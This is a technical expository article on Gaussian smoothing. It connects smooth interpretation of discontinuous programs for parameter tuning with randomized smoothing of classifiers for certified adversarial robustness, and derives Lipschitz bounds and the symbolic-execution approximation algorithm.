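# Smooth interpretation of programs and randomized smoothing of classifiers

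## Discontinuous programs, discontinuous classifiers and Gaussian averaging

Gaussian smoothing replaces a function by its average output when normally distributed noise is added to its input. The average varies gradually even where the original function jumps. Engineers have long used this operation to clean up signals and images, and mathematicians call it the Weierstrass transform. In 2010, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's *Smooth Interpretation* applied it to computer programs so that a numerical search could find good settings for a program's parameters. From 2018 onwards, machine learning researchers applied it to classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, to prove that small changes to an input do not change its label. This method is called randomized smoothing.

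### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function is continuous at an input if, for any tolerance on the output, the output stays within that tolerance for all inputs close enough to that one. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. This limits how fast the output can change, which continuity alone does not. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) give the example of the exponential function, which is continuous everywhere but has no Lipschitz constant because it grows steeper without limit.

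Discontinuities in programs usually occur at a branch, an instruction of the form "if a condition holds, do this, otherwise do that". A tiny change in the input can flip the condition and send the program down a different path (a sequence of branch outcomes). The output jumps only if the two branches give different results at the inputs where the condition flips. For example, the absolute value of x is x on one branch and −x on the other, but both are zero at x = 0, where the condition flips, so there is no jump. Sorting algorithms consist largely of comparisons, yet Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that sorting has Lipschitz constant 1, so if every number in a list moves by at most 0.1, every entry of the sorted list also moves by at most 0.1.

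Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama use a small program as an illustration. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns −2 if both are positive and 0 otherwise. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ rises from −0.001 to 0.001, the output falls by 2, a thousand times the change in the input. Shorter steps across zero increase this ratio without limit, so the program has no Lipschitz constant.

A classifier is in a worse position, because rewriting its branches could not make it continuous. A neural network classifier typically computes a numerical score for each label and returns the label with the highest score (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*). The scores may be continuous, but the label must switch abruptly somewhere on the straight line between two inputs with different labels, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog".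 Only a classifier that gives every input the same label is continuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same contrast between a continuous score and a discontinuous choice in route-finding. The length of the shortest route through a network of N roads has Lipschitz constant N with respect to the lengths of the roads, but the route itself can change completely when two candidates are nearly tied.

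### Stalled searches and flipped labels

For programs, discontinuity causes practical trouble in tuning. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give the example of a thermostat that turns a heater on below one temperature and off above another. An engineer knows how the room's temperature should change over time but not which thresholds would produce that. A second program can take the thresholds, simulate the room, and return an error, the distance between the simulated and desired temperatures. Tuning then means finding the thresholds that minimize this error.

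A local search does this by trying points near its current position and moving towards the better ones. The method in the 2010 paper, Nelder–Mead search, shifts a small cluster of trial points through the space. It needs no derivatives, so in principle it can run on a discontinuous function, but in practice it stalls. Suppose the two-input program above is the error to minimise, and the search starts at (−0.5, 1). Every nearby point returns 0, so the search cannot detect the lower value, −2, a short way to the right. Loops make the problem worse because a branch inside a loop can split the input space into a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of iterations. Derivatives do not help either. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, consider the simplest case, a function that steps from 0 to 1.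 Software that differentiates programs automatically reports a slope of zero at every point away from the step, which is correct but does not show which way to move.

In classifiers, discontinuities are a problem because an adversary can exploit them. Anderson and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input within some small distance of a given input to which the classifier assigns a different label. In a well-known case, researchers added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda and the network labelled the result a gibbon. A classifier has to jump between labels somewhere to separate pandas from gibbons, but it is a defect that the jumps lie so close to ordinary photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that stronger attacks later defeated most heuristic defences. This led some researchers to look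 for classifiers whose label they could prove constant within a known distance of an input.

### Parnas's remark and the replies to it

The idea that discontinuity sets software apart is older than either problem. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the United States government on computing for its planned missile defence system. He published the essays he had submitted with his resignation as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), and in the first he asked why software is so much less reliable than other engineering products. He argued that continuous functions describe analog systems, so small changes in their inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in their outputs, and an engineer who keeps the components within their operating range will meet no surprises. Early digital systems had few enough states to test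 them all. Computer hardware has many states but consists of repeated small parts that engineers can test separately. Software has neither advantage, and the functions that describe it, he wrote, "are not continuous functions, and traditional engineering mathematics does not help". He thought logic might replace continuous mathematics, because it can deal with discontinuous functions, but he judged the resulting expressions already too complex for programmers and for the computers of the day.

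De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had earlier listed "the absence of continuity" among the reasons why formal proofs about real programs are hard to justify. Parnas's requirement that changes in output be "correspondingly small" is slightly stronger than continuity, since a continuous function may be so steep that a small change of input still produces a large change of output. His requirement is closer to asking for a modest Lipschitz constant.

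That distinction weakens one later argument. Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved that for every software system described by discrete steps from state to state, there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on all legal states and is no more complex. They suggested that classical analysis could therefore, in principle, be used in software engineering. But the agreement holds only at the legal states, and a smooth curve can pass through separate points however much their heights differ. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, accepted the result and took up a referee's objection that software is discontinuous in another sense, because small changes to the code can cause large changes in behaviour.

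Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama open their paper with Parnas's remark and concede most of it, writing that programs may indeed represent highly irregular functions. They claim that a smooth function can approximate such a program and that the approximation is useful. Two years later, Chaudhuri and colleagues challenged the premise directly. They gave examples of everyday computations that are already continuous, including sorting and shortest-path lengths, but granted that complete software systems rarely are.

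### The smoothing integral

Let f be a function of d numbers and let σ, the smoothing width, be the standard deviation of the noise. The Gaussian average of f at the input x is

$$f_\sigma(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)\,] \;=\; \int_{\mathbb{R}^d} f(y)\,\varphi_{x,\sigma}(y)\,dy .$$

Here ε is a random vector whose d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, 𝔼 denotes the expected value, and φ with subscripts x and σ is the bell-shaped density of the noisy input, centred on x. The integral runs over every possible input y and weights the output f(y) by how likely the noise is to turn x into y. When x moves a little, these weights change only a little. The average is therefore continuous for any f with bounded output, even if f is discontinuous, and σ limits how steep the average can be.

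This is the definition of a smoothed program in Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, who write β for σ. Classifiers need one more step, because one cannot average the words "panda" and "gibbon". For each label c, take the function that equals 1 where the original classifier, called the base classifier, returns c and 0 everywhere else. Its Gaussian average is the probability that the base classifier returns c when the input is noisy, or the class probability of c. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) writes this out as the integral of that 0-or-1 function against a Gaussian density. It is the program integral with a different function put in. The smoothed classifier g then returns the label with the largest class probability:

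$$g(x) \;=\; \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=c\,].$$

Cohen and colleagues use this form, in which each noisy copy of the input counts as one vote for a label. Other researchers average the classifier's scores for each label and choose the label with the highest average. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls averaging scores soft smoothing and averaging labels hard smoothing, and both constructions also appear in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025). With either method, the averages are continuous, but choosing the label with the largest average makes the output discontinuous again.

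### A single step, then two

Two small cases can be solved exactly using the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, with Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

Take a function that returns 1 when x is greater than some threshold a, and 0 otherwise. Its Gaussian average is the probability that x plus noise exceeds a, and this equals

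$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-a}{\sigma}\right).$$

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama plot this curve for a threshold of 2 with smoothing widths of 0.5 and 3. At x = 1, one unit below the threshold, the step function returns 0, the narrower smoothing gives about 0.02 and the wider gives about 0.37. The wider smoothing therefore makes the step easier to detect from a distance. As σ shrinks, the curve steepens towards the step.

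One has to average the function before differentiating it. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger note that averaging the slopes of the original function at many sampled points near the step still gives zero, because each of those slopes is zero. The slope of the averaged function, however, is positive.

For the program that returns −2 when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the noise on each input is independent, so the probability that both noisy inputs are positive is the product of the two separate probabilities. The smoothed program is therefore

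$$-2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original program | Smoothed, σ = 0.1 | Smoothed, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2 | −2.00 | −1.42 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | −2 | −1.91 | −0.67 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.00 | −0.52 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.00 | −0.05 |

The search that stalled at (−0.5, 1) can now move, because with σ = 1, raising x₁ lowers the output at a rate of about 0.59 per unit. With σ = 0.1 the rate is roughly 0.00003, so the plateau is effectively back. But wide smoothing badly misstates the program's value at (0.2, 0.2). The smoothed program also only approaches −2 as both inputs grow without limit, whereas the original equals −2 wherever both inputs are positive.

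In the row for (0, 0), the original program returns 0, but the smoothed program returns −0.5 for every σ, however small. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama state a limit theorem that allows for such points. As σ goes to zero, the smoothed program approaches the original everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, such as the edge of a region. For example, a program that returns 1 when x is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise, has a Gaussian average of 0 everywhere for every σ.

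The same program can be treated as a classifier that labels a point "inside" when both coordinates are positive and "outside" otherwise. The class probability of "inside" is Φ(x₁/σ)Φ(x₂/σ), and the smoothed classifier returns "inside" wherever this exceeds one half. When the two coordinates are equal, they must exceed about 0.545σ. With σ = 1, the point (0.2, 0.2) has a probability of 0.34 of being "inside", so the smoothed classifier returns "outside" where the base classifier returns "inside". The smoothed classifier still has a sharp boundary, but the boundary is a smooth curve with no corner.

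### What receives the noise, and what one uses afterwards

When engineers tune a program, they add noise to the parameters, such as the thermostat's two thresholds, and keep the desired temperatures fixed. The smoothed program is used only to guide the search for good parameters. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama begin each search with a large σ and reduce it in stages. They repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the candidate for which the original program returns the lowest error. The thermostat then runs its ordinary code with the chosen thresholds and no noise.

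Randomized smoothing adds noise to the data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and keeps the network's parameters fixed. The smoothed classifier makes every prediction. Cohen and colleagues prove that its label is constant within a certified radius that depends on the class probabilities, a guarantee the base classifier lacks.

This difference affects how much harm an inaccurate average does. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic program or a large network. A poor approximation may send a parameter search the wrong way, but a bad candidate will show up when it is tested on the original program at the end. For a classifier, an overestimated class probability could make a guarantee false. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama approximate the integral by symbolic execution, which carries probability distributions through the program in place of numbers. They reject random sampling because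 nobody knows how to sample a program's inputs to cover every execution that matters to the average. Cohen and colleagues use random sampling, and their results hold with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants, given enough computation.

### Where the two lines of work began

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama took the operation from signal processing and computer vision, where practitioners routinely smooth a noisy signal before running a numerical search on it. They also compare it with the replacement of hard thresholds by S-shaped curves in neural networks, which made learning easier. As far as they knew, theirs was the first notion of smoothing for programs. They credit a 1991 note by Demillo and Lipton with the earlier idea of modelling software by smooth functions, but add that Demillo and Lipton identified no application for it. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger later combined smooth interpretation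 with automatic differentiation, and Randone, Doz and colleagues (2026), in *DeGAS*, developed a smoothing for probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers as they run.

For classifiers, Cohen and colleagues mention two similar earlier defences without guarantees. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee, for a method they called PixelDP, using inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support, and they dropped the name PixelDP because their proof did not use differential privacy.

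No author appears to have explicitly linked the two lines of work. Cohen and colleagues review several earlier uses of noise with neural networks but do not mention programs. Anderson and colleagues trace randomized smoothing to Lecuyer, Li and Cohen, and to nothing earlier. The related-work sections of Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger and of Randone and colleagues cover a wide range of work on smoothing and gradient estimation, but not classifiers. The closest connection is in Yu's lecture notes, *Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which use that name for an optimization technique. To minimise a function whose values can be computed but whose slopes cannot, the technique replaces the function with its average under noise and estimates the slope of that average from sampled values. Yu credits the Gaussian version to work by Nesterov and Spokoiny published in 2017. This is essentially the tuning problem,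 but the notes never mention programs, and they list the paper by Cohen and colleagues as further reading without comment.

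## How steep a Gaussian average can be

If a function's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, its Gaussian average cannot change by more than about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, however sharply the function jumps. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and assumes little about the function beyond a fixed output range. Class probabilities always satisfy this condition, but program outputs are often unbounded.

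### Moving the derivative onto the Gaussian

The average at x is the integral of f(y) multiplied by the Gaussian density centred on x. Since x appears only in the density, one can differentiate the density and leave f alone. The derivative of the density with respect to x is the density multiplied by (y − x)/σ², and y − x is the noise ε. Hence

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) \;=\; \int_{\mathbb{R}^d} f(y)\,\frac{y-x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_{x,\sigma}(y)\,dy \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,],$$

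where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes along each input. The right-hand side contains values of f but no slopes of f. Take the step that returns 1 above a threshold a and 0 otherwise, and set x = a. Positive noise lands where f is 1 and adds to the expectation. Negative noise lands where f is 0 and adds nothing. The result is positive, although the step's own slope is zero wherever it exists. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use this identity under the name Stein's lemma and note that it holds even for a classifier that returns bare labels, once one codes them as 0s and 1s.

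To bound the slope, pick any direction u, a vector of length 1. The slope of the average along u depends only on u·ε, the component of the noise in that direction. This is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so write it as σZ, where Z has standard deviation 1. Because f never exceeds 1 in size,

$$|u\cdot\nabla f_\sigma(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|Z|}{\sigma} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

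A bound on the slope in every direction is also a Lipschitz constant, because the change along the straight line between two points is at most the steepest slope times the length of the line. Salman and colleagues prove the bound for σ = 1, and rescaling lengths extends it to other widths.

### Halving the constant

This constant is twice as large as it needs to be. The proof allows f to have size 1 on both sides of x, as if it could return −1 on one side and 1 on the other. Adding a constant to f raises or lowers the graph of its average without tilting it, so one can subtract 1/2 from f before taking the bound. The function f − 1/2 never exceeds 1/2 in size, which gives

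$$|u\cdot\nabla f_\sigma(x)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{0.40}{\sigma}.$$

No smaller constant would hold for every function, because a single threshold attains this one. The average of the step at a is Φ((x − a)/σ), whose slope at x = a is 1/(σ√(2π)). With several inputs, a step across a flat boundary also attains it. The two-input classifier from the previous section comes close to this slope without reaching it. Its probability of "inside", Φ(x₁/σ)Φ(x₂/σ), rises most steeply near x₁ = 0 when x₂ is large, because the boundary there is nearly a single threshold. At the corner (0, 0), the slope is only about 0.28/σ.

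Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, also halve the constant of Salman and colleagues. They attribute the improvement to the extra assumption that the base function is itself Lipschitz, with a constant that may be arbitrarily large. Subtracting 1/2 makes that assumption unnecessary.

The assumption does help if the constant is known and moderate. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) explains why: the worst case in the proof is a function that jumps straight from 0 to 1, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot do that. It has to climb over a distance of at least 1/L. The steepest average then comes from a straight ramp of that width, and its slope is L times the probability that noise centred on the middle of the ramp stays on it:

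$$L\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2L\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

This is smaller than both L and 0.40/σ. Delattre and colleagues calculate that the reduction is largest, at 21%, when those two numbers are equal. They tested a bound of this type on an image classifier with a known Lipschitz constant of 5, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the network's own constant, 27% of the test images were both labelled correctly and proven to keep that label under any change of length 0.25 or less. The figure was 28% with the constant from smoothing and 39% with the combined bound.

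### Continuity and dimension

The proof requires f to be measurable, but f does not need to be continuous. Measurability is a technical condition that lets the integral exist, and any function that a program computes from arithmetic, comparisons and loops satisfies it. Such a function can jump at every branch without affecting the constant.

Bounding the steepness of a neural network directly is much harder. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the scores of any feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention have a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an estimate, but it is usually far too large. With smoothing, the user sets the constant by choosing σ, without examining the network's internals.

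The number of inputs d does not appear in the bound either, because the slope in any one direction involves only the noise in that direction. The constant is the same for a program with two parameters and for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. *Surface measures and convergence of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck semigroup in Wiener spaces* (2010) gives a Lipschitz bound even in infinitely many dimensions, and it depends only on the amount of noise and the largest size of the function. The smoothing there is slightly different, since it shrinks the input towards the origin before adding noise.

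The length of the noise vector, however, does grow with dimension. It is typically about σ√d, or about 194 for that photograph when σ = 0.5. The constant limits how much the average changes when x moves by a distance of, say, 1, but the inputs being averaged are typically about 194 away from x.

### A tighter limit near 0 and 1

The constant 0.40/σ does not depend on the average, but the slope can reach it only where the average equals one half. If the average is 0.99, f must return values close to 1 on almost all noisy inputs, so it can differ only a little from one side of x to the other.

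Salman and colleagues measure the average f_σ(x) on a different scale, using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ. A standard normal variable stays below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The value of Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.84 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Salman and colleagues prove that for any measurable f with values between 0 and 1, the function Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

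Fix x and let p be the average there. The slope of the average along u is 𝔼[f(x + ε)Z]/σ, so the task is to find how large 𝔼[f(x + ε)Z] can be when the mean of f(x + ε) is p. Intuitively, f should place its high values where Z is largest. Let h be the function that equals 1 when Z ≥ c and 0 otherwise, with c = −Φ⁻¹(p), so that h also has mean p. Then for any permitted f,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,(h-f)(Z-c)\,]\;\ge\;0 .$$

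Where Z ≥ c, h is 1 and f is at most 1, so neither factor is negative. Where Z < c, h is 0 and f is at least 0, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative. Since h and f have the same mean, the terms with c cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\,[fZ]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,[hZ]\;=\;\int_c^\infty t\,\varphi(t)\,dt\;=\;\varphi(c)\;=\;\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p)),$$

where φ without subscripts is the density of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope of the average is thus at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(f_σ) is the slope of f_σ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1/σ. Salman and colleagues prove the same maximum by contradiction: if a function other than h attained it, a single exchange that moves high values to where Z is larger would give a larger expectation.

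The division requires p to lie strictly between 0 and 1, a condition that *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) states when it applies the result to networks that turn images into lists of features. The excluded values cause no problem. Gaussian noise can reach every region of the input space, so if the average is 0 or 1 at one point, f must equal that value almost everywhere, and the average is the same at every other point.

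Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved the result independently and without derivatives. They wanted guarantees for saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Those scores can take any value between 0 and 1, while the existing lemma of Cohen and colleagues covered only functions that return 0 or 1. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced each score with a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability equal to the score, which leaves the average unchanged. The lemma then identifies the worst case for a shift δ of the input. Among all functions with average p at x, the average falls most if the function is 1 on a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ and which the shift moves away from. This gives

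$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\; f_\sigma(x+\delta)\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Applied to the probabilities of two competing labels, these inequalities yield the certified radius.

The table compares the two limits, first as slopes and then as the lowest value the average could reach after x moves a distance σ.

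| Average at x | Steepest slope, constant alone | Steepest slope, Φ⁻¹ result | Lowest value after a move of σ, constant alone | Lowest value after a move of σ, Φ⁻¹ result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40/σ | 0.40/σ | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.40/σ | 0.18/σ | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.40/σ | 0.027/σ | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.40/σ | 0.0034/σ | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Raising the average from 0.99 to 0.999 gains almost nothing with the constant alone, but with the Φ⁻¹ result it rules out most of the fall that was still possible at 0.99. Salman and colleagues remark that their two bounds give the same guarantee when two labels are almost tied. That is true of the halved constant when both labels have probabilities near one half, but their own constant, √(2/π)/σ, gives a guarantee only half as large.

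A classifier with a flat boundary is the most exposed to a shift that an adversary aims straight at the boundary, but it changes its label least often under a random shift. The second claim follows from a theorem of Borell about two correlated Gaussian points. Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space is the most likely to contain both points. Mossel and Neeman (2012) proved in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* that essentially no other set does as well.

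### Outputs without a limit

If the outputs of f span a range M instead of 1, dividing f by M shows that the Lipschitz constant of the average is M/(σ√(2π)). The program that returns −2 or 0 has M = 2, so the slope of its average is at most 0.80/σ. At (−0.5, 1), where the search stalled, the slope for σ = 1 is 0.59, fairly close to that limit. With σ = 0.1 the limit rises to 8, but the slope at that point is almost zero, so a bound that rules out jumps in the average does not guarantee a slope that a search can use.

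Once outputs have no limit, there may be no constant at all. The language in which Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama define smoothing includes multiplication, so x² is a one-line program. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(x+\varepsilon)^2] \;=\; x^2 + 2x\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \;=\; x^2+\sigma^2 .$$

Gaussian smoothing turns x² into x² + σ², so the slope is still 2x, which is unbounded for any σ. Smoothing can also make a function steeper. The average of x³ is x³ + 3σ²x, so the slope at x = 0 rises from 0 to 3σ².

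For some programs the average does not exist. The Gaussian density falls off like exp(−y²/2σ²), so the integral for a function that grows like exp(y²) is infinite once σ reaches about 0.71. A program with a short loop can grow even faster. For example, suppose a program starts with z = 2, squares z once for each whole number from 0 up to, but not including, x, and returns z. At x = 5 it returns 2³², about four billion, and each increase of 1 in x squares the result. Its average is infinite at every input and for every σ.

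Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama write in *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* that a smoothed program has derivatives of every order at every point, but this is true only if the integrals converge. The paper's programming language allows only linear assignments, which does not ensure convergence, because three nested loops can double a number n³ times on input n. The approximation they compute avoids this problem, and they prove that its slope grows at most linearly with the input, as long as σ stays above some fixed positive value.

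A real computer caps its numbers, typically at about 10³⁰⁸, so M is finite in practice, but the resulting constant is far too large to be useful.

A program with unbounded outputs can still have an average with a useful Lipschitz constant. If the original program has Lipschitz constant K, its average does too, because adding the same noise to two inputs leaves the distance between them unchanged. Sorting therefore keeps its constant of 1. The average also has a Lipschitz constant if the program stays within a bounded distance of a Lipschitz function. For example, rounding x down to a whole number jumps at every whole number and has no largest output, but the result differs from x by less than 1, so its average has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + 0.40/σ. Finding a constant for a program therefore requires examining the function first, whereas the same constant holds for the class probabilities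 of every base classifier.

### Letting σ shrink

If f is bounded and continuous at x, its average at x tends to f(x) as σ goes to zero, because almost all the noisy inputs fall where f is close to f(x). At a smooth edge between two regions, the average tends to the midpoint of the values on either side. For the step at a, the average at x = a is 1/2 for every σ, even though the program returns 0 there.

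A smoothed function can approach the original as the noise goes to zero even if the original is continuous nowhere. A proof in *Continuous improved Hölder and reverse Hölder inequalities for Gaussian random vectors* (2026) relies on the fact that smoothing gives bounded measurable functions a common Lipschitz bound at each positive noise level, while the mean absolute difference between each function and its smoothed version goes to zero with the noise. For example, the function that returns 1 at every fraction and 0 at every other number is discontinuous at every point. Its average is 0 for every σ, which matches the function everywhere except at the fractions, whose total length is zero.

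For a single step of height 1, the area between the step and its average is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the average's steepest slope is about 0.40/σ. Halving σ halves the area and doubles the slope. The largest gap does not shrink, because just beside the threshold the average is close to 1/2 for every σ, while the step is 0 or 1. With N such steps, the total area can be as large as about 0.80σN. A program whose loops divide its inputs into many regions therefore needs a smaller σ for its average to resemble it, and a smaller σ allows the average to be steeper.

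Gaussian smoothing removes a feature at an isolated point, however small σ is. The program "if x = 0 then 1 else 0" averages to 0 for every σ, because x plus noise equals 0 with probability 0. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's language has no equality sign, but it can express this test by requiring that neither x > 0 nor 0 > x holds. More generally, if two programs differ only on a set of zero volume, their averages are identical at every σ. If the error in a tuning problem is lowest at one exact setting but not low at nearby settings, the smoothed error has no dip there to guide a search.

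Widening the feature changes this. If the program returns 1 when x is within 0.01 of zero and 0 otherwise, its average at x = 0 is 0.008 for σ = 1, 0.08 for σ = 0.1 and 0.68 for σ = 0.01. The feature shows up in the average once σ is about as small as the feature's width, which never happens for a single point because its width is zero.

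## Computing a smoothed program by symbolic execution

Small programs such as the step and the two-input example have averages with short formulas. But no algorithm can compute the average exactly for every program, as Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama note in *Euler*, their guide to an optimization tool of that name. Smooth interpretation approximates the average by running the program once on a description of all the noisy inputs, instead of many times on individual ones.

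### A distribution in place of numbers

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama first define an idealized run in which the variables hold a probability distribution instead of numbers. The distribution starts as a Gaussian centred on the input, with standard deviation σ. An assignment transforms the distribution, and a branch splits it in two. The part that satisfies the condition goes down one path and the rest goes down the other, each weighted by its probability. Where the paths meet again, the run adds the weighted parts. The mean of the final distribution is the Gaussian average.

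The distributions soon become too complicated to store. A Gaussian cut at zero has a sharp edge, and later instructions distort the distribution and cut it again. After the assignment x₁ := x₂ the two variables are always equal, so all the probability lies on a line and the distribution has no ordinary density. By the end, the distribution encodes what the program does on every path. The result of a loop is the limit as the number of iterations grows, and that limit may not exist. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama assume that it does, and describe this part of their paper as "fairly informal".

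### The 2010 algorithm

The algorithm used in practice stores the distribution as a Gaussian mixture, which is a list of components. Each component has a weight, and a mean and standard deviation for every variable. The algorithm starts with one component of weight 1, whose means are the input values and whose standard deviations all equal σ.

At a branch, the algorithm computes the probability p that each component satisfies the condition. For the condition x > a, this is Φ((μ − a)/s), where μ and s are the component's mean and standard deviation for x. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of conditions joined by "and", and subtracts the probability from 1 for "not". It then sends a copy of the component down each path, multiplying the weight by p on the true path and by 1 − p on the false path. The copies keep the old means and standard deviations, so a component on the path for x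 > 0 still includes the part of its Gaussian below zero.

For an assignment, the algorithm evaluates the right-hand side at the current means, stores the result as the new mean and leaves the deviation unchanged. After x := 10x, for example, the deviation of x should be ten times as large, but the algorithm keeps the old one. After z := 0, z is certain to be 0, but its recorded deviation is still σ. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama accept this inaccuracy to keep the rule simple.

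Where two paths meet, the algorithm joins their lists of components. This loses nothing, but the list would eventually hold one component for every path through the program. The user therefore sets a limit N, and when the list exceeds it, a procedure called Restrict merges components in pairs. For two components with weights w and means μ, the merged mean and the cost of merging are

$$\mu' = \frac{w_a\mu_a + w_b\mu_b}{w_a+w_b},\qquad \text{cost} = w_a\,\|\mu_a-\mu'\| + w_b\,\|\mu_b-\mu'\| .$$

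Restrict repeatedly merges the pair of components with the lowest merging penalty until N components remain. The merged component has the combined weight of the pair, and its deviation grows with the squared distance between the old means. The penalty is low for pairs that are close together or have little weight, so Restrict merges these first. The algorithm therefore follows paths separately when they are both likely and unlike the others, and summarizes the rest.

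The algorithm treats a loop as a repeated branch. On each pass, part of the weight leaves the loop and the rest goes through the body again. The algorithm never rescales the weights inside a branch to add up to 1, so the weight still in the loop estimates the probability that a run gets that far. When this weight falls below 10⁻⁸, the algorithm stops unrolling the loop. At the end of the program, it multiplies each component's mean output by the component's weight and adds up the results.

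On the two-input program, this procedure gives the exact formula found earlier. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct because the noise terms on x₁ and x₂ are independent, and ignoring the cut causes no error because each path outputs a constant.

Neither condition holds in general. If a program tests x > 0 and x > 1 together, the product rule gives 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 at x = 0 with σ = 1. The correct probability is 0.16, because any x above 1 is also above 0.

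### When the output depends on the variable tested

A one-line program from the 2010 paper, which keeps x if it is positive and otherwise sets it to 0, shows the effect of not truncating the Gaussian at a branch. At x = 0.5 with σ = 1, the probability of a positive noisy input is Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69. The algorithm sends a component with weight 0.69 and mean 0.5 down the first path and a component with weight 0.31 down the second, where the assignment changes its mean to 0. The output is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 ≈ 0.345.

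The exact average is about 0.698, twice as much. The noisy inputs that reach the first path are the positive ones, and their mean is about 1.01. The algorithm uses 0.5, the mean of all the noisy inputs, including those that went the other way. The exact average for any x is

$$x\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where φ is again the standard normal density. This is a special case of a formula that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama published in 2011. The version printed in the 2010 paper has a 2 where √(2π) should be, which would give 0.79 here. The algorithm computes only the first term, so it is too low by σφ(x/σ), an error of at most 0.40σ.

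| x | Original program | Algorithm, σ = 1 | Exact average, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 2.01 |

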